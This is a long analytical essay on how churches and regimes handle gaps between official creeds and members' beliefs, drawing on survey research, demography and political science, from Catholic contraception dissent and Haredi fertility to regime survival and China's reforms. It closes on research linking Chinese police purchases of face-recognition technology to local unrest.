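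American Catholics had already begun to change. The demographers Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass found that 30% of married Catholic women under 40 used a method of contraception forbidden by the Church in 1955, 51% in 1965 and 68% in 1970. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, reported that the share of Catholics who approved of artificial contraception for married couples rose from 45% in 1963 to 83% in 1974. In the replacement model used earlier for Western Europe, about 18% of adults are replaced in eleven years, so replacement can explain at most about 18 points of that 38-point rise, and the rest must have come from adults changing their minds.

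In a February 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), 84% of US Catholics said the Church should allow birth control, nearly unchanged from 83% a year earlier. Most Catholics in each of the seven countries surveyed in 2024 agreed, including 86% in Argentina, according to the Catholic News Agency (2024).

Pew's question did not separate artificial methods from natural ones, as the Catholic Review pointed out. The Church permits couples to avoid pregnancy by timing intercourse, so a few respondents may have been endorsing the existing rule. But Catholics' behavior suggests that most were not. The Guttmacher Institute, which campaigns for access to contraception, calculated from 2006–2008 survey data that only about 2% of Catholic women who wanted to avoid pregnancy relied on natural methods.

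Dissent is widespread even among the devout. The Catholic Review gives the share of weekly Massgoers who want birth control allowed as 72%.

For half a century the Catholic Church has neither revised nor enforced its rule against artificial contraception, despite a wide gap between the rule and its members' views. Discretion among the clergy helped. In September 1968, for example, Canada's bishops declared that Catholics who had tried and failed to accept the teaching could follow their own judgement in good conscience. Many lay Catholics seem to have rejected the rule while still accepting the Church's authority.

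The gap may still have done the Church considerable harm. Greeley found that weekly Mass attendance among American Catholics fell from 71% in 1963 to 50% in 1974, and he blamed the encyclical. Protestant attendance held up in those years, which suggests a specifically Catholic cause. But the Church also replaced Latin with everyday languages in its worship that decade, which could have unsettled people too. In Pew's 2025 survey, 28% of American Catholics said they went to Mass at least weekly.

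These surveys also leave out people who no longer call themselves Catholic. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, more than four in ten Americans raised Catholic had stopped identifying as Catholic, and the most discontented were presumably more likely to do so.

### Attendance goes first

Individuals and populations seldom go from devotion to unbelief in one step. In *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) compared adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries that Pew surveyed between 2008 and 2023. They looked at weekly attendance, whether people called religion very important in their lives, and whether they identified with a religion.

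Young and old differed in different ways depending on how religious their country was. In Senegal, which is very religious, the young attended worship less than their elders but were just as likely to call religion important and to claim a religion. In Denmark, one of the least religious countries, few people of any age attended, and the main difference was that the young were less likely to claim a religion. Countries in between tended to show gaps on all three measures. Stolz and colleagues infer that attendance declines first, then the importance people give religion, then affiliation, and they estimate that the whole process takes close to 250 years.

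Their explanation is that people give up the most demanding part of religion first. Attending services takes time every week, so people stop doing it before they stop claiming an affiliation, which takes none. The change mostly happens between generations. Parents who have stopped attending may still tell their children that faith matters, but the children do not see them sacrifice anything for it, so they are not convinced and end up less religious than their parents.

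If this is right, ignoring a rule while staying in the church may be a stage on the way out. A Catholic who attends at Christmas and disregards *Humanae Vitae* still belongs, but her grandchildren may not. However, people can keep calling themselves Catholic for a long time. *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe* compares people born between 1930 and 1979 in Britain, France and the Netherlands. In the youngest cohort, nearly 60% of the British and 53% of the Dutch had no religion, while most of the French still called themselves Roman Catholic, perhaps because the label is part of being French.

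Most of the evidence for the sequence compares countries at one time, which shows a path through time only if religious countries are following the less religious ones. Stolz and colleagues tried to check this with 17 countries surveyed at least five times over about 40 years. They found the same order, but some countries fitted it badly, and South Africa became more religious on every measure. The surveys also cover only a small part of the 250 years the sequence is supposed to take.

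American data suggest that the gap between young and old is not just an effect of age. *Generational and Time Period Differences in American Adolescents' Religious Orientation, 1966–2014* compares people surveyed at the same age in different years. Adolescents in the 2010s were less religious than those in earlier decades. Attendance declined more than the importance of religion did, which fits a sequence in which attendance falls first.

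The share of Americans with no religious affiliation rose from about 5% in the early 1970s to 29% in 2021, according to *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*. Some researchers think the losses came mainly from the moderately religious, while the highly committed held steady as a share of the population. Others think the United States is following Europe after a delay.

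Departures of either kind change the makeup of the remaining membership. Suppose 40 of a church's 100 members accept its doctrine and 60 do not. If half of the dissenters leave, 40 of the remaining 70 accept it, so agreement rises from 40% to 57% although nobody has changed their mind. The church's legitimacy gap narrows, and its leaders face less pressure to revise the doctrine.

### How the Latter-day Saints changed their rules

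The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, has twice reversed a rule that its leaders had presented as God's will. In the 1840s its founder, Joseph Smith, privately taught as a revelation that a man could have several wives. The church's leaders publicly announced this doctrine, called plural marriage, in 1852.

The United States government set out to stop polygamy in the Mormon church. In 1879 the Supreme Court ruled that religious belief was no defence against a charge of bigamy. A law of 1887 dissolved the church as a legal corporation and allowed the government to seize its property, and the court upheld the seizure in May 1890. That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would obey the law and advised members to do the same. He later told them God had shown him that if polygamy continued, the church would lose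 its temples and its leaders would go to prison.

Members had been moving away from plural marriage before then. The historian Kathryn Daynes found that the share of people in Manti, Utah, living in plural families fell from about 43% in 1860 to about 25% in 1880. Prosecutions may account for little of that fall, since few took place before the 1880s. Still, pressure from Washington forced the announcement, so the case offers little evidence about whether members' changing views alone would have been enough.

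The leaders did not declare the old revelation false, and it is still in the church's scripture. Some leaders went on quietly approving plural marriages until 1904, when another president threatened offenders with excommunication. Some believers rejected the change and formed separate groups, a few of which still practise polygamy.

The second reversal concerned race. From 1852 the church barred Black men of African descent from its priesthood, which it gave to nearly all other male members from the age of 12. In 1969, after civil rights protests against the church's university, church leaders repeated that the ban came from God. In June 1978 church president Spencer Kimball announced a revelation that ended the ban.

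Kimball was 83, so the change didn't come from a young cohort reaching the top. Succession still mattered, because two presidents who had firmly defended the ban had died in 1972 and 1973, and the church always chooses its longest-serving apostle as the next president, whatever his views. The church was also growing in Brazil, where it was about to open a temple and where local leaders often could not tell who had African ancestors. Historians disagree about how much weight to give Brazil, American criticism and Kimball's own long unease with the rule.

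In both cases the church could change its teaching without admitting that it had been wrong. Latter-day Saints believe that God still gives instructions to the president, so a new revelation can replace an old one. In 2013 the church disavowed the theories that earlier leaders had used to justify the ban, but it did not call the ban itself a mistake. The church kept growing after both changes, from fewer than 200,000 members in 1890 to about 4 million in 1978 and more than 17 million now, though the rolls include many people who no longer attend. The polygamous groups that rejected revision remained small.

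Paul VI had no such option, because Catholics believe that public revelation ended with the apostles. The two churches differ partly in their rules for changing doctrine. A founder can choose those rules, and later leaders may regret the choice.

### Growing by birth

The Amish, a Christian group known for travelling by horse and buggy, have kept much stricter rules than most churches and are growing fast. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 live in North America, 32% more than in 2017. They had 200 congregations in 1951, according to the college's *Population Growth*, and now have 3,285.

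The Amish population grows mainly because families are large and 85% or more of Amish children join the church as adults. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) reports just over six children per woman in both census surveys and the directories that Amish communities print. Hardly any of the growth comes from converts. Amish America's *Study* describes a search that found 154 of them in nearly a century.

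Haredi Jews, also called ultra-Orthodox, are a much larger case. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) puts their number in Israel at 1.31 million, or 12.9% of the population, with 6.2 births per woman. The Israel Democracy Institute counts 1.45 million and 6.5 births, according to Israel National News, which shows how much the estimates depend on how researchers identify Haredim.

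The growth of such a group depends on births and retention together. If nearly every child reaches adulthood and nobody joins from outside, then

adults in the next generation per 100 today = 100 × (births per woman ÷ 2) × share of children who stay

The table applies this to the Amish and to three branches of Haredi society. The Haredi birth rates come from Regev and Miletzky. The losses come from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* and were measured in 2017 among people aged 20 to 64. The last row uses Stone and colleagues' recent figure for American women in general.

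| Group | Births per woman | Share who stay | Next generation per 100 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasidic Haredim | 7.0 | 94.6% | 331 |
| Lithuanian Haredim | 6.6 | 91.4% | 302 |
| Amish | 6.0 | 85% | 255 |
| Sephardi Haredim | 5.3 | 73.6% | 195 |
| American women in general | 1.66 | 100% | 83 |

With 28 years between generations, the Amish population would double about every 21 years at this figure, close to Elizabethtown College's estimate of 20. A group with six births per woman could lose two out of every three children without shrinking, while a group with 1.66 would shrink even if it kept them all.

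The same arithmetic changes the balance between a community's branches. If the Hasidic and Sephardi branches were equal in size today and these rates held, the Hasidim would be nearly three times as numerous after two generations. The branch that loses the fewest people to the outside world would have more influence over the community, so a religious population can become stricter while thousands leave it every year.

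The rates won't hold exactly. Haredi fertility has been falling since 2004 and is at its lowest in 40 years. The Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) projects a drop to 4.3 births per woman. Departures are rising too. Among Israelis born between 1993 and 1997, the Israel Democracy Institute found ten times as many leaving the Haredi community as joining it. But even with 4.3 births per woman and today's losses of 13.5%, every 100 Haredi adults would be followed by 186 in the next generation.

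Projections of the Haredi share of Israel's population vary widely because small differences in assumptions compound. Regev and Miletzky expect Haredim to make up about 23% of Israelis in 2065 if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman and 18% if it falls to 5, while a widely used official projection gave 32%.

Differences in birth rates between religious and secular families can hide a country's secularisation. Israel is one of the exceptions in Stolz and colleagues' paper, and Hackett (2025), a co-author, explains why. Many older Israelis are secular, including immigrants from the former Soviet Union, while a large share of young Israelis were born to Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox parents. Younger Israelis are therefore about as religious as their elders, even though more Israeli Jews have become less observant than have become more observant.

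About 64% of the people who had left the Haredi community still called themselves religious or very religious. At least 28% of leavers aged 19 to 25 had parents who had joined from outside, so some leavers were reversing their parents' choice.

The communities also relax some of their practices. Stone and colleagues found modest signs of birth control among the less strict Amish and none among the Amish who farmed without telephones. In Israel, the share of Haredi primary pupils in state-supervised Haredi schools rose from 0.6% in 2014 to 7.8% in 2026. Regev and Miletzky attribute this to economic pressure rather than a change in ideology, though parents who choose such schools for economic reasons may still raise children with different expectations.

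### Do strict churches keep people because they are strict?

In 1994 the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the *American Journal of Sociology* that strict rules can make a church stronger. Members provide much of what a congregation offers, such as warm services and help in trouble. Someone who contributes little can still enjoy these things, and half-hearted members make them worse for everyone. A church can't easily measure enthusiasm, but it can see whether people obey a dress code or give up alcohol. Such rules make the half-hearted choose whether to "participate fully or not at all", in Iannaccone's words, quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008).

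Suppose a congregation has 50 committed members who give ten hours a week and 50 half-hearted members who give two, for an average of six. Committed members get one point of benefit for each hour of that average, and the half-hearted, who care less about religion, get 0.3, so they receive 6 and 1.8 points. The church then requires odd clothing, and the embarrassment takes 3.5 points from every member. The half-hearted leave, because even a congregation made up entirely of committed members would give them only 3 points. The average rises to ten hours, and each committed member now receives 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 points, up from 6.

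The congregation is half its former size, but its members are better off. If the clothing took away more than 4 points, though, the committed would be worse off than at the start, and if it took away more than 10, they would leave too.

The Amish seem to fit the theory. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives figures for three branches in Ohio in 2005. The very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97% of their children, the Old Order 86% and the more relaxed New Order 60%. Carvalho's *Religious Clubs* cites research by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler showing that nineteenth-century religious communes were stricter than secular ones and lasted far longer. But Sosis and Bressler also found that demanding rules went with a longer life only in the religious communes, apparently because members needed a belief that made sense of the sacrifice.

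The Amish figures have other possible explanations. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who has long studied the Amish, noted that conservative families tend to live in more secluded places, so the outside world seems distant and intimidating. Members also face penalties for leaving. U.S. Religion Census' *Appendix D* explains that a baptised adult can hardly stay inactive for long without facing sanctions, including shunning and excommunication. Iannaccone's theory concerns who chooses to join and stay, but some members may stay because they fear losing their families.

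In 1996 the sociologist Gerald Marwell replied to Iannaccone that researchers still did not know whether strict churches were strong, let alone why. Enthusiastic people may prefer strict churches, in which case the rules would reveal commitment without creating it. Iannaccone could accept part of this, since his theory says the rules sort people.

A more damaging objection is demographic. Conservative Protestant churches, which were stricter, grew in the United States during the twentieth century while mainline churches shrank. In 2001 Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde calculated that higher birth rates and earlier childbearing among conservative women explained about three-quarters of the change. On that evidence, strictness contributed less through screening than through the families that strict churches encourage.

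Makowsky (2010) argues in *A Theory of Liberal Churches* that the theory explains groups that demand extreme sacrifice or none, but not the many ordinary churches that ask for something in between. According to *An Economic Theory of Church Strictness*, models in this tradition predict that demanding sects stay small because monitoring costs rise with size. If that is right, a government would have serious difficulty applying a sect's methods to a whole country.

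### What a state can and cannot copy

Greksa (2002) describes how every adult in an Old Order Amish family must decide publicly whether to join the church, with a fairly good idea of the consequences. Those who decline never become members. A state acquires nearly all its members at birth and can't ask each cohort to accept the creed or leave. A government could impose a dress rule as strict as any sect's, but people who dislike it would remain in the country, so the rule would create resentment without screening them out, which could have made it worthwhile.

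Ruling parties can choose their members, but they have more trouble than strict churches keeping out the insincere. People who join a strict church usually lose some standing in the wider society, which deters those who don't believe, while joining a ruling party brings jobs and housing, which attracts them. The Bolsheviks worried about careerists soon after they took power and expelled about a quarter of the party's members in 1921. A party would have to make membership a burden to screen as a sect does, and it would then struggle to recruit enough people to run the country.

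Governments can let unhappy citizens go. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave or protest, and that they may protest less when leaving is easy. But when people leave, a state loses workers and soldiers as well as critics. At least 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, about half of them under 25. The government then built the Berlin Wall to stop the departures, which kept dissatisfied people in the country along with the workers it needed.

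Cuba has allowed far more people to leave. Its official statistics show the population falling from about 11.2 million at the end of 2021 to just over 10 million two years later, mainly because of emigration. The exodus followed the largest protests in decades, in July 2021. It may have removed many potential protesters, but nobody can measure how many protests it prevented. Departures can also encourage those who stay to protest. In 1989, seeing thousands of East Germans leave through Hungary helped bring others onto the streets, and Hirschman later revised his argument to allow for this.

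Loyal citizens could in theory outnumber everyone else by having more children, as the Haredim outgrow secular Israelis. Suppose 20% of a country supports its creed and has four children per woman, while other citizens have 1.6. If 85% of the loyalists' children stay loyal and nobody else's children convert, loyalists would be 33% of the next generation and 47% of the one after. Even with this large gap in fertility, that would take nearly 60 years. The loyalists would also have to retain as large a share of their children as the Amish do, without the seclusion that helps the Amish.

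## Do regimes fall when people's values leave them behind?

Franco's regime lasted until his death, although many young Spaniards no longer shared its beliefs. East Germany's collapsed within three years of losing the support of its apprentices. Iran's is still in power, although a large majority seem to want religion and government separate. Three countries are too few to show which outcome is usual, and political scientists who have compared many more still disagree about how much a people's values affect whether its government survives.

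### Governments that match their societies

The American political scientist Harry Eckstein proposed in the 1960s that a government performs well when it exercises authority in much the same way as the institutions around it, such as families, schools, firms and clubs. He called the way people in an institution give and follow directions its authority pattern. In *Congruence Theory Explained* (1997), he counted a government as performing well if it lasts, avoids political violence, keeps its members' support, and can make decisions and carry them out.

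Eckstein's theory depends partly on the idea that people dislike moving between roles that demand opposite behaviour. For example, a woman who grew up arguing with her parents may work in a ministry where nobody may question an order, so she has to suppress that habit at work. Eckstein thought that people try to remove such contradictions, so conflicting authority patterns tend to become more alike.

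He gave most weight to the institutions that supply a government with its leaders or teach future leaders how to behave, such as Britain's elite boarding schools. In a fixed-goal regime, the equivalent might be a party school, a seminary or an officer academy. If the regime kept these institutions strict, it could perhaps tolerate much change in ordinary families.

Eckstein developed the idea from Britain, a stable democracy, and Weimar Germany, an unstable one. He then tried it on Norway, about which he knew almost nothing except that its democracy was old and secure. He predicted that authority would look similar throughout Norwegian life, and research there in 1964 and 1965 supported the prediction. Families, schools, unions and parties all valued equality and participation, and even a 28-member society of film critics had a written constitution.

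This prediction was risky, so it is better evidence than an explanation devised after the event. But the same man made the prediction and judged the result, and it covered only one country. Eckstein conceded in 1997 that a convincing test with hard data was probably impossible then, because hardly anyone had studied authority outside government. Horn, in *From Congruence to Consonance*, criticized the theory as so complex that researchers could hardly confirm or disconfirm it.

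The theory also allows a fixed-goal regime to survive, because society may adapt instead of the government. Eckstein expected the institutions that were hardest to change to prevail. He suggested that modern states, with their police, officials and money, were becoming harder to change than the societies they rule. A state with enough control over schools and workplaces might make its society resemble it.

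### Did free people make free governments?

Inglehart and the German political scientist Christian Welzel used surveys to measure a similar idea. They defined self-expression values as the importance people give to individual choice and freedom, and scored countries from 0 to 1 on five answers: whether people trust others, have signed or might sign a petition, tolerate homosexuality, feel happy, and put liberty among their country's top goals.

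Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 book, *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, treats values that favour freedom as a demand for it and democratic institutions as the supply. When people want more freedom than their government allows, they withdraw their support and join movements against it. Suppressing them becomes harder, until the rulers split or give way. In a democracy, people with the same values defend the system they have. Inglehart and Welzel added in *Changing Mass Priorities* (2011) that some of these attitudes are as stable as standard social indicators, so there is no good reason to leave them out of statistical work on democratisation.

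Countries where self-expression values are common tend to be democracies, but this could be because living in a democracy teaches people those values. The Allies imposed democracy on West Germany after the war, and trust grew later. In 1959–60, only 19% of West Germans thought most people could be trusted, compared with 49% of Britons and 55% of Americans. By 2013, 45% of Germans thought so.

Something in a country's history might also have produced both its people's values and its level of freedom. Suppose one country has always scored 0.7 on values and 7 on freedom, and another has always scored 0.3 and 3. Comparing the two, each extra 0.1 in values goes with an extra point of freedom. But neither country's scores have ever changed, so we can't tell from them what would happen to the second country's government if its people became more liberal.

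In *Democracy by demand*, published online in 2015, Dahlum and Knutsen therefore compared each country with itself over time. They used the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which ran in five waves between 1981 and 2009. Most countries had taken part only a few times, so they estimated the missing years from other information, including regional opinion polls and economic data. They measured democracy with the ratings of the American organisation Freedom House, which run from 1 to 7, and with Inglehart and Welzel's preferred index, which combines those ratings with a measure of corruption.

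The table shows how the link between values and Freedom House ratings changed as the analysis improved. The models also differ in some other ways, but all of them use values from seven years before the ratings.

| Comparison | Extra freedom that goes with 0.1 more on the values scale |
|---|---|
| Between countries, close to the 2005 analysis | 0.44 points |
| Between countries, with more characteristics taken into account | 0.30 points |
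| The same, with estimates for countries that lacked data | 0.04 points |
| Within each country over time | 0.01 points |
| Within each country, allowing for democracy's effect on values | −0.01 points |

Only the first figure is even weakly distinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error around the fourth, the effect is at most about 0.11 points, which is tiny on a seven-point scale. With Inglehart and Welzel's own index, the link was stronger between countries but also disappeared within them. When Dahlum and Knutsen tested the reverse, whether democracy affects values, long experience of democracy was associated with more liberal values in every version they tried.

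They had at most five surveys per country, so they had to estimate more than three-quarters of the yearly figures. Any change in people's values that the estimates missed could not show up as a predictor. They tested the procedure by hiding known figures and predicting them, which worked well. But it is easier to predict a figure for a year between two surveys than for a country where nobody had measured opinions for a decade.

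### Pressure that builds for decades

Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse (2016), in *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization*, replied that this type of analysis cannot detect the process they propose, which they compare to an earthquake. People's demand for freedom rises slowly while the supply stays the same, and the tension grows until a sudden change of regime brings the two back into balance.

Suppose a country's values become steadily more liberal for 40 years, while its government stays the same for 30 and then democratises in a single year. The objection is right that a comparison of yearly changes would find almost no link, because in 39 of the 40 years values change and the government does not. But several of Dahlum and Knutsen's models compare levels, setting each year against the country's own average. In the example, the ten democratic years are also the ten with the most liberal values,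 which gives a correlation of 0.75. These models could therefore detect a sudden transition if the data covered the years before and after it. They would miss pressure from changing values that had not yet led to a transition when the data ended.

Dahlum and Knutsen also estimated the chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy. Freedom is scarce in every dictatorship, so the tension should be greatest where people want freedom most. In four of the six versions of this estimate, more liberal values went with a slightly lower chance of democratisation, but none of the six results was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is better evidence against the earthquake model than the yearly comparisons, although transitions are rare and the estimates are imprecise.

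Dahlum and Knutsen (2016) replied with a note called *What Counts as Evidence?*, and the dispute is still roughly about that question. If pressure can build indefinitely without visible effect, no quiet period can count against the earthquake model. Kuran's account of hidden opposition has the same difficulty. To test the earthquake model properly, its supporters would have to say beforehand how large a gap a regime can survive, and for how long.

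Welzel's later work suggests that the gap may be smaller than polls imply. *Democracy Misunderstood* (Welzel and Kirsch, 2017) found that many people who say they support democracy understand it in authoritarian ways, and argued that this lends legitimacy to undemocratic rulers. Iranians who approve of both democracy and a strong leader who ignores parliament may be an example. *A Tale of Culture-Bound Regime Evolution* (Welzel, 2017) followed democracy's spread from 1900 to 2016, and its published version concludes that public support for democracy helps it only where people also hold liberal values.

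### Nothing else to choose

Adam Przeworski, a Polish-American political scientist, doubted that legitimacy explains why regimes survive. In a 1986 essay on transitions to democracy, he pointed out that some dictatorships had lacked legitimacy from the beginning and still lasted about forty years, so regimes can survive without it. If we infer from their survival that they must have had some legitimacy, we can't then use legitimacy to explain why they survived.

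Przeworski thought the real danger to a dictatorship was an organised alternative that people preferred, not a loss of legitimacy. A citizen who despises the government can only obey or get into trouble while she is on her own. Her choice changes once a party, union or church offers her something to join that has some chance of winning.

Poles had been sceptical of Marxism since at least the 1950s, but the Polish government faced its most serious challenge only after August 1980, when striking workers founded Solidarity. Within about a year the union had nearly ten million members. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and banned the union, but enough of it survived underground to negotiate in 1989.

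By this reasoning, a regime can survive a wide legitimacy gap if it keeps its opponents from organising. Iranians who reject clerical rule are divided between monarchists and supporters of a secular republic, and no opposition party inside the country can bring them together. Many of them might prefer either system to the present one, but they can't easily act on that preference.

Przeworski's view is harder to apply to East Germany, where the main opposition group, New Forum, was only a few weeks old when Leipzig's crowds grew. East Germans could see an alternative in West Germany, which was next door and broadcast in their language. But if a foreign example counts, nearly every dictatorship has an alternative, and the theory becomes much less precise. Beliefs about legitimacy may also affect which alternatives people prefer. A generation that no longer accepts the regime's creed probably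 has more alternatives it could support, and should find it easier to organise one.

### Three supports

In *The Three Pillars of Stability* (2013), the German political scientist Johannes Gerschewski combined these explanations, arguing that autocracies rest on legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation persuades people that the regime deserves their support because of its creed or its results. Repression ranges from shooting demonstrators to harassing a critic or denying him a job. Co-optation ties influential people to the regime by giving them posts, contracts or seats in parliament, so they would lose out if it fell.

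A government can make up for weakness in one source of support by relying on another. Soviet tanks brought János Kádár to power in Hungary in 1956, and his government executed more than 200 people for their part in the uprising. By the 1960s he was releasing prisoners and offering more consumer goods, and he asked little of people except that they not oppose him. The regime lasted until 1989 without much belief in its founding doctrine.

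Dahlum and Knutsen used similar reasoning to explain why liberal values need not produce democracy. Rulers who see that their people want freedom have more reason to spend on repression and co-optation. They can pay for services that reduce discontent while withholding whatever helps people coordinate, such as a free press. Iran had fairly high self-expression values in the surveys Inglehart and Welzel used, and Dahlum and Knutsen cite its government's practice of cutting off the internet and telephones during unrest.

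The supports are not fully interchangeable. Co-optation needs money, which a regime may lose when oil prices fall or enemies impose sanctions. Repression depends on the loyalty of the regime's own staff, who have to carry it out, as Weber pointed out.

Gerschewski's framework is more useful for describing regimes than for predicting their fall. In hindsight, researchers can always find a support that had weakened if the regime collapsed, or one that had compensated if it survived.

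### When soldiers change sides

The evidence is more consistent on what happens once people are in the streets. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, and soldiers and police found it harder to shoot when the participants included their relatives and neighbours.

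In a 2008 article, Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that a nonviolent campaign's odds of success were 46 times as high if members of the security forces defected. Odds are different from probability. A campaign with a 30% chance of success without defections, or odds of three to seven, would have about a 95% chance with them.

An effect this large is a reason to doubt the direction of causation. Soldiers can see which side is winning, and many probably defect when a regime is about to fall anyway. Defection at that stage is more a part of the collapse than a cause of it. Even so, a government facing a determined crowd has few options if nobody will fire, and it is hard to think of one that survived long without any armed support.

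Whether soldiers share the crowd's values depends partly on whom the regime recruits. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Egypt's army, which conscripted men from across the population, did not fire on the crowds in Cairo, and its generals eased President Hosni Mubarak out of office. The generals also had their own reason to want him gone, since he seemed to be preparing his son, a civilian, to succeed him. In Bahrain, where most citizens are Shia, the Sunni royal family had recruited its forces mainly from Sunnis, including many foreigners. Those forces cleared the protesters' camp in the capital, while troops from Saudi Arabia helped secure the country.

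If Bahrain's method works, a regime can limit the effect of generational change on its army, without changing anyone's mind, by recruiting from a minority, a loyal region or another country. The Chinese government did something similar in 1989, when it relied on soldiers from the countryside.

Governments may also be getting better at surviving protest. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of the nonviolent campaigns of the previous decade had succeeded. She attributed this to both the governments and the campaigns themselves, which had been smaller on average and relied more on street marches than on strikes.

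### Regimes born in revolutions

In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way asked why some autocracies survive military defeat, economic disaster and mass discontent. They found that, among autocracies since 1900, those that began in violent social revolutions lasted nearly three times as long on average as the rest. About 71% of the revolutionary regimes survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the others.

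Levitsky and Way think that a radical creed helps a regime mainly through the enemies it makes. Revolutionaries who seize land, attack the clergy or threaten their neighbours soon face civil war or invasion. Some lose, as the Khmer Rouge did to Vietnam in 1979. Those who win have usually destroyed the old army, the landowners and other independent centres of power. Their leaders have learned to stay together, and the commanders of their security forces fought beside the politicians. Bolivia's more moderate revolutionaries of 1952 faced less resistance, built weaker institutions and lost power in a coup in 1964.

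Iran fits this account well. The Revolutionary Guards began as a militia in 1979 and became a large army during the war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Veterans of that war went on to run much of the state, and their loyalty did not depend on what most Iranians thought of clerical rule.

These advantages weaken as the founding generation dies. The founders trusted one another because they had faced danger together, which their successors had not. The successors may also lack the confidence to use force that the founders gained by winning a war. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, troops reached Moscow, but their commanders hesitated to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. By then, no one in the leadership had taken part in the 1917 revolution, and few had fought in the Second World War.

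This differs from the generational change in the surveys. Successive generations can move away from a creed for decades while veterans hold the regime together, so turnover among the veterans may matter more than turnover in the population. An Iranian who went to the front at 20 in 1980 is now 66. Israeli strikes hastened the change by killing several of the Guards' senior commanders in June 2025. But younger officers may also have faced danger together in the wars of 2025 and 2026, and it is too early to know whether this will have the same effect.

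Levitsky and Way's figures come from only about twenty revolutionary regimes. Several of these are still in power, so the ageing pattern is based on even fewer cases. Mexico's ruling party kept power until 2000, more than eighty years after its revolution, without a war to renew its leaders' loyalty.

### How China's party changed its goals

When Mao Zedong died in September 1976, China's Communist Party had the advantages of a revolutionary regime, and it could choose whether to keep his creed. In February 1977 its newspapers declared that the party would uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. This policy, which people called the "two whatevers", would have made his goals fixed.

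Deng Xiaoping and his allies set out to break it. An article in May 1978 argued that practice was the only test of truth, so results could show that Mao had been wrong. That December the party's leaders declared that modernisation had replaced class struggle as their main task. In 1981 a formal resolution blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution, the upheaval he had launched in 1966, but held that his achievements outweighed his mistakes. This allowed the party to abandon much of what he had done while keeping his portrait over Tiananmen Square.

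Some of the change came from below. In late 1978, eighteen farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide their collective's land among their households. Officials could have punished them for breaking the rules, but the provincial party leader, Wan Li, was already tolerating such experiments, and harvests improved. Within a few years, China's leaders had made household farming national policy.

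The party later justified these changes at its 1987 congress by announcing that China was in the "primary stage of socialism", which would last at least a hundred years and allow private business. Communism remained the official goal, but people alive then would not have to be ready for it.

A younger generation did not force these changes. Deng was born in 1904 and joined the party in the 1920s. As a veteran of the revolution, he could revise its creed without seeming to betray it, and Mao's death gave him the opportunity. Vietnam's Communist Party began similar reforms in December 1986, five months after the death of Le Duan, who had led it since 1960.

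The new policies raised incomes quickly for decades, which gave people a different reason to accept the party's rule. The share of Chinese who accept it sincerely is uncertain. Surveys that ask directly find support above 90%, but in list experiments, which hide individual answers, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found support between 50% and 70%. Even the lower estimate is probably more than the party could have won if it had stayed committed to collective farms and class struggle.

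China's example doesn't prove that revising its creed keeps a regime in power, since Gorbachev also revised Soviet doctrine and the Soviet Union collapsed. The two reforms differed in many ways. For one, most Chinese still worked on farms and could gain quickly from a change in the rules. North Korea's regime has outlasted its founder by more than thirty years with far less economic reform, although it replaced Marxism-Leninism in the constitution with its own doctrine in 1992.

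Deng also set a limit that Gorbachev did not. In March 1979, three months after the turn to modernisation, he named four principles that nobody was allowed to question: the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. His successors have greatly stretched the meaning of the first and last, but have left the principle of party leadership unchanged.

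## What has AI surveillance done for autocrats so far?

The Chinese Communist Party has treated its own leadership as beyond question since 1979, and its police have bought a great deal of face recognition technology. It could help a regime by reducing protest, making people obey rules they would otherwise ignore, or changing what they believe, and these effects are easy to confuse. Because of the cameras, a woman in Chengdu might avoid a demonstration and stop crossing the road on red while still thinking that the party has no right to rule. Only a change in her beliefs would narrow the legitimacy gap.

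Most of the good evidence is about protest. There is less on obedience, and the surveys that come closest to measuring belief mainly cover whether people approve of surveillance itself.

### Face recognition and the weather

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of face-recognition software. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers also collected 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database that automatically sorts news stories from around the world. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats, such as talk of a boycott.

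Police bought more face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

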